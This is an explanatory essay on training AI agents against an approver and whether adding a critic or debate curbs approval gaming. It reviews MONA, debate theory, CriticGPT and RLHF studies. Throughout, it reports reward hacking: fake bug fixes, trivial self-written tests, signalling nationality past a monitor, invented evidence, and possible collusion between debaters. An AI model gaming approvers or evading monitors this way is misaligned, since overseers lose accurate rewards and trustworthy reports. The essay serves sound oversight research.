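# Does giving an AI's approver a critic reduce approval gaming or only move it?

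## Training an agent on approval, and giving the approver help

Approval-based training teaches an AI agent by rating what it proposes to do. For example, a user might tell a coding agent, a language model that edits software, that a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accent. The agent proposes a change to the code, and an approver, which may be a person or another model, reads the change and scores it, say 0.8 out of 1. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring proposals more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the agent is good at writing changes that the approver scores highly.

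An agent trained on approval may not be good at fixing software. Suppose it wraps the crashing line in code that catches the error and silently leaves the name blank. The crash is gone, the change is short and tidy, and an approver who never tries an accented name may well score it above a real repair. Training uses only the score, so if the fake repair is easier to write, the agent drifts towards fake repairs. This is approval gaming, which means earning a high score from the approver with an action that isn't good.

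One remedy is to give the approver a critic, a second model that argues about each proposal before the approver decides. Some people hope the critic will point out the blank name, so that the agent has to learn real repairs. Others worry that the agent will learn a different fake, with a fault that the critic misses or the approver dismisses.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Approval gaming is a form of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for an agent that gets a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. This usually happens because the agent is rewarded for a proxy for what the designer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) is a proxy for working code, and user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. According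 to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The problem gets worse with more training. How hard training pushes the agent towards higher scores is called optimization pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pattern in which a high proxy score goes along with real quality early on. Strong optimization pressure then moves the agent towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the scores for these outputs depend mostly on superficial marks of quality. So an approver that is good enough for a lightly trained agent may be useless for a heavily trained one.

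*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer rewriting the prompt for an agent that looks for defects in code. A judge model scored the agent's written rationales and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer changed the prompt so that the agent wrapped every rationale in boilerplate full of those keywords. The score went up, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

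Frontier coding agents often show the same tendency when automatic tests supply the reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested tried to hack the reward, despite a hardened environment. Rogero cites an audit by the company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. Neither finding involves an approver who reads and judges a proposal, but together they make it likely that a capable agent in training would exploit an approver's weaknesses.

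### MONA: taking away the long game

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the hack takes several actions, at least two of which are each necessary but not sufficient. The multi-step kind worries them more because an early action can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and because a long plan can lead the agent into situations that no human knows how to judge. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets only the multi-step kind.

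Ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard way of training by reward, makes multi-step schemes pay. When the agent acts at step $i$, training credits that action with

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later rewards. An action that earns nothing now but makes later rewards easy to collect gets reinforced for it, whether or not anybody understood what it was for.

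MONA cuts the sum off after the first term and adds a forecast:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the action, and $r^A_i$ is the approver's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approver scores the next step in the same way, and that score doesn't change the reward for the earlier action. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, because the approver's estimate rewards steps that look useful for later, but training now encourages only foresight that makes sense to the approver. An action that rigs a later score earns no extra reward for doing so, because the later score is not in the sum. The paper proves a small theorem that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

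The experiment closest to the coding example is Test-driven Development. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gets a small Python problem in plain English and first writes ten tests for it. A fixed language model, standing in for the approver, rates whether each test is valid and correct, but isn't instructed to check whether the tests cover the problem. The agent then writes code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, less a small penalty for length. The experimenters prompted the agent to start out as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. The agent can exploit this setup by writing correct but trivial tests, then trivial code that passes them. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, described a typical case in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The task is to count something in a list, the only test is an empty list with the answer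 zero, and the code always returns zero.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent found the loophole. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests, which the experimenters held back as ground truth for whether the code was correct. With MONA and the same rewards available, the agent earned a lower measured reward but a higher ground-truth score. This pattern appears across ten random seeds for each method.

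Filan asked Lindner why the agent did not write correct but trivial tests, which should earn full marks at the first step under MONA too. Lindner answered that the rater, though told to look at correctness, probably slightly favoured more thorough tests. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thinks the rater's preference is realistic, since a human approver would also find it odd to see the same test over and over. His defence is reasonable, but it means the result probably depended on an approver that scored the good action slightly above the bad one.

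A loan experiment from the same paper shows that MONA works only if the approver judges an action by how good it looks beforehand, without seeing any outcome. The agent summarizes a loan application, a monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality, and the agent then decides from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicts the right decision every time, and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor didn't catch. Under MONA, it reached roughly 70% accuracy, the most possible without nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the approver's forecast with a trial run, in which a frozen model made the decision from the summary and the result became the approval. With that change, the agent conveyed nationality through the summary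 even under MONA.

The agent can still cheat by choosing a single action because it looks good. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post about the paper, write that MONA does "nothing at all" about this single-step reward hacking. In Test-driven Development, their agent sometimes did it by writing a long if-else statement that recognized each test and returned the expected output. The length penalty happened to outweigh the reward gained this way. The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to control current approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action before the approver scores it, which MONA allows, can make single-step hacking more likely. The paper's advice is to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and to combine MONA with scalable oversight, which covers methods that help an overseer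 judge work that is too hard to judge unaided.

A critic is one such method. A commenter on the blog post sketched the combination, in which one model argues for each action, another argues against it, and a third judges, with the judge's evaluation becoming the agent's reward. The commenter then asked whether training would "basically hack the judges". Someone conceded in reply that the method works only if the human and the AI debaters together are not so hackable that their feedback is useless. The respondent called this assumption "pretty safe" for agents short of superhuman ability, but offered no experimental evidence.

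### Three ways to score one action

An assisted approver is a judge together with the material it reads before scoring. The judge, a person or a model, gives the final verdict, and a critic argues about the action before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares three set-ups on mathematics problems, and the same set-ups could be applied to any proposed action.

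- **Judge alone.** The agent, whom they call Alice, writes a solution. The judge reads the question and the solution and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and the share of votes in favour is the agent's reward.
- **Judge plus critique.** A critic, Bob, reads the question and the solution and writes a critique. The judge reads all of it before voting. If the agent earns $r$, the critic earns $1-r$, so the critic profits whenever it talks the judge out of approving.
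- **Judge plus critique and rebuttal.** The agent answers the critique, and only then does the judge vote. The rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

Each player also has private reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. The judge stays fixed throughout and is deliberately a weaker model, to imitate a future in which overseers are less able than the systems they oversee. The agent and critic are the same model under two different prompts, and both roles train together. Bob is therefore a co-trained critic, unlike a frozen critic, which would stay the same while the agent learned.

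Some notation will save words later. Write $a$ for the action and $c$ for the critique. The unassisted score is $J(a)$, and the assisted score is $J(a,c)$. The agent wants $J(a,c)$ high and the critic wants it low, the same split that *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives in formal terms: the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. If both play perfectly, training leads to

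$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

For any action $a$, the critic finds the critique $c$ that lowers the score $J$ most, and the agent picks the action with the highest remaining score. Adding a rebuttal $b$ gives $\max_a \min_c \max_b J(a,c,b)$. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed games of this kind and suggested one debate per action for agents that act in an environment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts such a game as a success if the first player answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium, meaning every state where neither player gains by changing strategy.

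Real critics are not perfect players. Some invented numbers for the accented-name bug show what follows.

| Proposed change | Good? | $J(a)$ | $J(a,c)$, perfect critic | $J(a,c)$, real critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the error, leave the name blank | No | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Handle accented names properly | Yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Handle them, but corrupt names already stored | No | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

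With no critic, the agent learns to leave the name blank, which scores 0.90. With a perfect critic, it learns the proper repair, because 0.70 is the highest score still available. With the real critic, which never checks the stored names, it learns the change that corrupts them, which scores 0.80. Corrupting stored data is a blind spot of this assisted approver, meaning a class of bad actions that the critic does not expose or the judge does not reject.

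The perfect-critic column assumes that true objections sway the judge, and do so more than false ones. Each score in it is the minimum over every critique the critic could write, including false ones. If false objections sway the judge as easily as true ones, the proper repair also falls to 0.20 and the game stops favouring good work. If the judge ignores true objections, the blank name keeps its 0.90 however well the critic argues.

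### What "it only moves the gaming" can mean

People who doubt that critics help often say that a critic only moves the gaming somewhere else. Three different claims hide in that phrase.

The strongest version of the claim that a critic only moves approval gaming is that assistance gives no gain at all. An agent trained against $J(a,c)$ takes as many bad actions as one trained against $J(a)$, only with different faults. This surely happens in some settings. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic tasks only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. How often real critics fail to meet that condition is an empirical question.

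Another version of the claim is that the gain is real but further training will erase it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) takes roughly this view of learned reward models and monitors, arguing that they raise the barrier to a hack without removing the hack. It predicts that reward models that train against the agent will probably work in the short term and fail under greater optimization power. A short experiment can't refute this, because even if the assisted agent is ahead when training stops, more training might still erase its lead. The length of a run therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the lead was still growing when the run ended.

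The mildest claim is that the gain lasts but some gaming remains, which even supporters of critics could accept. Suppose an agent trained with an unassisted approver makes 40 bad proposals in every 100, and the approver accepts 36 of them. An agent trained with a critic-assisted approver makes 15, and the approver accepts 14. The approver's false-positive rate, the share of bad actions it accepts as good, has risen from 90% to 93% because training has removed the bad proposals that the critic could catch. Yet the second agent does far less harm. Anyone who looked only at the approver's error rate would conclude that the critic had made matters worse, so the main measure has to be the quality of the agent's actions by ground truth.

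The same experiment can support one of these claims and refute another. Suppose the assisted agent still beats the unassisted one on ground truth at the end of a long run, but gets a new kind of bad change past the critic. For that setting, the result refutes the claim that there is no gain, weakens the claim that training erases the gain, and shows that some gaming remains. If the assisted agent instead starts well ahead and its lead keeps shrinking as training continues, the result shows that there was a gain and supports the prediction that training would erase it.

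## Why a critic might make gaming harder

The case for a critic starts from a 2018 claim by Irving and colleagues that when two models argue in front of a judge, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They added that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

One example from Irving and colleagues shows why lying might be hard. Two players see a photograph of a cat, and the judge doesn't. One player has to pretend it's a dog. They can say whatever they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. The honest player says that the middle of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit to an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. Each lie has to fit more of the picture than the last, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel,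 which the honest player reveals. Irving and colleagues played this game and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal experiment.

They hoped that, if the bet was good, both players would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium. Self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself, might get close to that equilibrium, since it had produced strong play in Go and chess. They also hoped the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained with no safeguard. An agent that proposes actions would then gain nothing by hiding a fault, because the opponent would find it and the judge would recognize it.

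### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues support the bet with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose the judge can only carry out a quick check, $H$. If an agent supplies an answer $x$ to a question $q$, the judge can settle any question whose answer is easy to check once somebody shows it. Now let a critic reply with an objection $y$. The judge can then settle questions of the form

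$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

In words, there is an answer $x$ that passes the check no matter what objection $y$ the critic raises. This is the $\max_a \min_c$ game from the previous section, with a yes or no instead of a score. Each further round lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

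For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a billion, which is too many numbers for the judge to check. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and Bob points again. After about thirty splits, they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done only some addition and one easy test, and Alice could win only by giving the right total at the start.

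The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and players who always play optimally, so Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists later theoretical work, including a 2025 analysis of when debate stays sound even if a player obfuscates its argument.

*AI Safety via Debate* also reports one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge picked the digit that looked more likely. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence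 about training, because neither player could fake a pixel and a search program chose the moves.

### What a critic adds to a fixed judge

An unaided judge reads every action but isn't rewarded for finding the action's weakest point. If the judge never tries an accented name, it will accept the blank-name fix in every program the agent touches. A critic is rewarded for lowering the score of the action in front of it. In a 2026 blog post about their debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that the agent therefore has to write a solution that survives whatever critique the critic chooses after reading it.

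As with the accented-name bug, this helps only if true objections sway the judge more than false ones. A critic that can tailor its objections to a bad action can also use that ability to accuse a good action falsely.

Another reason to want a critic is that recognizing a fault can be much easier than finding it. A reviewer might need an hour to notice that a repair corrupts stored names, but only a minute to confirm it once someone points to the line. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, ruling on one step of a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters agree that free functors are the left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them then denies that free functors are unique. The judge doesn't know what these terms mean, but can still see that the denial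 contradicts what both debaters accepted. Irving and colleagues admit that the example will leave readers uneasy.

For this to work, the critic needs a fault small enough to point to, which some faults are not, and a judge willing to change its mind. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. If the agent opens with something false that the judge already believes, the critic may have no argument that persuades the judge. The task can also remove the critic's advantage. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes only on the final answer, which can be correct even if an earlier step is wrong, so a judge shown the wrong step may still have to solve the problem itself.

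A judge good enough for today's agent may also be too weak for next year's. If the critic comes from the same model as the agent, it improves whenever the agent does. Kenton and colleagues think debate has a better chance of scaling than alternatives such as updating the reward model during training, because debate "utilises the policy itself [the agent] to assist the judge". Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides evenly matched, since an agent much stronger than its critic could tell lies the critic can't refute. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

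The weak point is that a model that gets better at writing solutions may not get equally better at criticizing them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) are optimistic only if models' ability to refute grows along with their general skill at arguing. A critic that shares a model with the solution writer could also share its gaps in knowledge. If the model doesn't know that a certain library function fails on old data, it still won't know this when given the critic's prompt.

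Lastly, an agent keeps changing during training, and a critic that trains with it can change too. Suppose the agent stops using blank names because the critic catches them, and starts corrupting stored names instead. A frozen critic that doesn't check stored names will miss this for the rest of the run. A co-trained critic is rewarded the first time it happens to mention the stored names and the judge agrees, so it learns to mention them more often. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that co-training was essential.

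For this to work, the critic has to remain good at finding flaws. Irving and colleagues describe how training can erode that skill. Both players learn to be honest and to point out flaws, but with no lies left to expose, they lose the ability to expose them. One player then returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents these cycles, but they knew of no theory that guaranteed it. A critic also can't learn from an objection it never tries. If it never mentions stored names, or the judge doesn't reward it for doing so, no amount of further training together will teach it to raise that objection.

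### Google DeepMind's case in 2026

The blog post by Kenton and colleagues makes the most direct recent case for debate. They hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless there is "something added" to prevent this, and they say debate can serve that purpose. They base this partly on their own runs, in which every agent trained directly on the judge's scores learned to fool the judge, whereas debate held the gaming back on the same mathematics tasks.

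If they are right, a cleverer judge only delays gaming. The judge in their debates is also fixed, but the agent has to get past both the judge and the critic, and the critic keeps learning.

They think developers will need model judges whatever the risks, because much of what people want from an agent is "fuzzy". A coding agent should write code that others can maintain, and no automatic test measures that. One attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to read quickly. They expect today's models to supply the reward for training the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. They also worry that an agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could learn more broadly that the ends justify the means. Preventing that is their main reason for wanting accurate rewards.

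The critic is used only during training, to make the reward more accurate. Users get only the agent's first response, without the critique or any rebuttal. A debate run every time someone asks a question has a different aim, because the arguments themselves have to be useful to whoever reads them.

The 2026 team can tolerate a critic that lies because they care only about the quality of the agent's first response. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest case available, whether or not it is true. A real flaw should make for a stronger case, so the critic has a reason to look for one. If there isn't one, the critic may make something up, and the team still counts the debate as working correctly. In Irving and colleagues' version, both debaters may argue for the same answer, and they listed the absence of anyone "rewarded for fooling the human"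 among their reasons for optimism. By contrast, the 2026 critic is rewarded for fooling the judge whenever the agent's answer is right.

The team can tolerate lies from the critic that lower every answer's score about equally, but not lies that work best against good answers. Suppose that after all the true objections, a careful repair scores 0.8 and a short fake one scores 0.6. If the critic's lies take 0.2 off both, the careful repair still wins and the agent learns to write it. But a longer repair may give the critic more to attack. If lies take 0.4 off the careful repair and 0.1 off the fake, the fake wins by 0.5 to 0.4 and the agent learns to write fakes. The team's critics made "a lot of silly, surface level attempts" to win the judge over, and the team had to cap the length of critiques to stop these attempts from succeeding.

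The team acknowledges that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Two copies of a model that was already misaligned could collude, for instance if the critic held back its criticism of the agent's worst actions. To prevent this, the team proposes starting debate training early, with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and keeping the two sides' rewards opposed. They would not rely on debate to control a model already suspected of being misaligned, unless it had first been trained this way.

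### CriticGPT

In 2024, nobody had this kind of evidence about agents trained against a critic, but researchers did have evidence that critics and debates could help judges. The most practical example was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI built it.

Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of each sabotaged program. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. Finally, a search procedure sampled 28 critiques for each program and picked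 one by weighing its predicted quality against the number of problems it raised.

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the critic's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the critic caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers did. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, which give a more natural comparison, contractors preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time.

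McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a human reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened only 6% of the time. Part of that gap is probably because the critic had already selected the suspicious answers, but that selection is useful too.

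CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial problems much more often than humans did, though less often than ChatGPT. The models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real problem. Contractors working with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and included fewer false complaints than the critic alone. McAleese and colleagues didn't know what balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training an agent.

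### When debate helped judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two models read the story and argued for different answers. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotes that a tool had verified against the text. The main comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

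| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mostly through best-of-N sampling, which generates several arguments and keeps the one a preference model rates most likely to convince the judge. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This was about the best evidence available at the time that an opponent can turn pressure to persuade into pressure to tell the truth. But the result depended heavily on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

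The results were less clear across more kinds of task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but they call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the same caveat in its summary of the experiments of this period. In the 2024 study, debate did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. On the other tasks, it gave a weaker judge little or no benefit, and it made the text-only results worse when the judge was as strong as the debaters. Extra rounds of debate didn't help.

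One variant, open debate, looks more like an agent with a critic. One model defends the answer it would have given anyway, and another model attacks that answer. Compared with judges who heard a lone consultant defend its own choice, judges in open debate noticed wrong answers far more often but did somewhat worse when the answer was right. That seems a good tradeoff for training, since an agent learns to game its approver when it is rewarded for wrong answers.

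Arnesen and colleagues also trained the debaters. Their model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, played both sides of debates about the same sort of stories and learned to prefer speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the model before this training. Training consultants to be convincing brought no such gain.

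After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while consultants repeated themselves. When a judge not used in training scored the same models, the debaters' win rates stayed in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. This is a form of approval gaming, and the debaters seem to have done less of it.

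Arnesen and colleagues found that having an opponent helps the judge, but they found little sign that it helps in the expected way, by exposing flaws that change the judge's mind. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, neither written in reply to the other. The judge was also as accurate on single-round debates, in which neither side can reply, as on two-round debates.

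### Why an accurate judge can still be gamed

Most of these studies measure how often a judge is right about a fixed collection of arguments or programs. During training, however, the collection changes as the agent finds the judge's mistakes and produces more of whatever causes them.

Suppose an assisted judge reviews 1,000 proposed code changes, half good and half bad. It accepts all the good ones and wrongly accepts 10 bad ones, all of which corrupt stored data, so it is 99% accurate. Another judge wrongly accepts 40 bad ones and is only 96% accurate, but its mistakes have nothing in common. The 99% judge may well be worse to train against, because its mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn. If the agent learns to corrupt stored data every time, nearly everything it proposes will be both bad and approved.

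A critic may also add nothing on ordinary outputs, which the unaided judge already handles well, but still help once an agent has learned to fool that judge. The disappointing results from Kenton and colleagues in 2024 are therefore weak evidence against training with debate. They described their experiments as a proxy, and said that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's verdicts.

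Best-of-N puts some pressure on the judge, but it can only choose among outputs the model already produces. Training can make the model produce outputs it would almost never have produced before. Arnesen and colleagues did train their models, but each debater had to defend the answer it was assigned, whereas an agent chooses what to propose. Approval gaming is largely a matter of choosing the bad action that is easiest to defend.

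McAleese and colleagues knew that the right experiment would be to train one agent on ratings from contractors who have the critic's help, train another on ratings from contractors who don't, and compare the code the two agents write. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better agent. They said it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases from the ratings and introduce new ones. If the new biases are consistent, training on them could make the agent worse.

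## Why a critic might only move the gaming elsewhere

The agent gets one score for each action, no matter how many models review it. A score of 0.8 has the same effect on training whether the action was good, the critic missed a fault, or the judge disregarded the fault. Sceptics therefore argue that a critic changes which bad actions are rewarded, but that some still will be.

### Judge and critic make one score

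Write $S(a)$ for the average score that action $a$ earns once the critic has had its say:

$$S(a) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,[J(a,c)]$$

Training pushes the agent towards actions with a high $S(a)$, just as it would push it towards actions with a high $J(a)$ without a critic. The judge and the critic both make mistakes, so $S$ overrates some bad actions, such as the change that corrupts stored names.

Wang and colleagues offer a more general hypothesis to organize known cases of reward hacking. In their account, any evaluator reduces many human concerns to a score, so quite different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Training then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. It isn't obvious that a critic would avoid this problem.

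The judge in these debates is frozen, so as the critic approaches perfect play, $S(a)$ approaches $\min_c J(a,c)$, which depends only on the action and the judge. Supporters can answer that the agent never faces a fixed score because a co-trained critic keeps changing. But Google DeepMind's own hypothesis, that strong optimization finds the flaws in any fixed provider of reward, would still apply to the end point of debate training. This objection seems fair, although that end point may be far away and may have few flaws.

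Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a much stronger claim about a related case, in which a designer gives a very capable agent an imperfect reward function and the agent finds the plan that maximizes it. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward function carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. They compare this with an agent that knows nothing, such as a robot run by a random neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world to get its reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results.

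Their proof covers fixed rewards for outcomes, so it supports the sceptics only by analogy when an approver scores a proposed action directly, as in MONA.

### An invented example

The combined-score argument shows that bad actions can slip through, but not how many will. Some invented numbers show what that depends on.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's candidate actions are good, 60% are plainly flawed and 10% are subtly flawed. The approver reviews each action $k$ times, independently, and the agent keeps only the actions that pass every review. A larger $k$ stands for more optimization pressure. If the approver accepts good, plainly flawed and subtly flawed actions at rates $g$, $p$ and $s$, the good share of what remains is

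$$\frac{0.3\,g^k}{0.3\,g^k + 0.6\,p^k + 0.1\,s^k}$$

| Approver (invented numbers) | $g$ | $p$ | $s$ | Good share, $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 90% | 80% | 28% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Judge with a sound critic | 85% | 5% | 80% | 70% | 85% | 98% |
| Judge with a critic that also makes unfounded objections | 75% | 5% | 80% | 67% | 61% | 11% |

Without a critic, the judge slightly prefers plainly flawed actions, perhaps because they look tidier, and over fifty reviews that preference leads to near-total failure. With a sound critic, the judge rejects most plainly flawed actions. It then approves good actions 85% of the time and subtly flawed ones 80% of the time, and each further review widens the gap.

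When the critic also raises unfounded objections, it exposes just as many flaws, but good actions now pass less often than subtly flawed ones. The share of good actions among the survivors rises to 72% after two reviews and then falls. From 31 reviews on, the surviving actions are worse than the agent's original batch. After one review, the results with the two critics differ by only three percentage points, so a test on a fixed set of outputs could easily miss a difference that decides the result of training.

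Under strong pressure, the outcome depends on whether good actions outscore the best-disguised bad ones. If those bad actions are rare, that helps only temporarily. For example, if the sound critic's case also includes one action in a thousand with a flaw so well hidden that it passes 90% of reviews, the good share is still 93% after fifty reviews, but only about 50% after a hundred.

The example is more favourable to the approver than real training, which could also teach the agent to disguise its flaws better and so raise $s$. But even the critic that raises unfounded objections does better than the judge alone at every level of pressure in the table, so the sceptics' claim that a critic gives no gain at all would require a worse critic than this one.

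### Why the remaining faults may be harder to notice

In the example, one review by the judge alone lets through 54 plainly flawed actions and 8 subtly flawed ones out of every 100 candidates. With a sound critic, it lets through only 3 plainly flawed actions but still 8 subtly flawed ones.

Suppose a developer spot-checks the approved actions but notices only plain flaws. Without a critic, the developer would find that 54 of the 86 approved actions are bad and would know that something had gone wrong. With the critic that makes unfounded objections, there is less gaming, but the developer would find almost nothing after ten reviews, even though 39% of the approved actions are bad, and so would have little warning of a problem.

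*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can produce errors people miss. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally trains an agent on scores from a reward model trained to predict human ratings. The study did not use a critic. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge 250 outputs per task from before training and 250 from after it. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, could run their own tests on the programs, and earned more when they were right.

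| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue for wrong answers without contradicting itself. Before training, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

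For programs, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, although training had never used those tests. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their tests. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

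Wen and colleagues warn that developers "might not easily notice" this, because the outputs can fool them just as they fool other people. A probe on internal activations did little better than chance at spotting the model's flawed programs, though it was almost perfect at spotting those from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code.

Other researchers later examined the study's code and disputed what the study shows about ordinary training. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The agent saw only the start of the passage, and in nearly nine cases out of ten that wasn't enough to settle the question. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

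They reran the experiment that used the general reward model. This time both models saw the full passage, and a newer agent model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the gaming disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the agent learned little, but reward didn't rise while accuracy fell, as it had before. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original gaming. They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming experiment.

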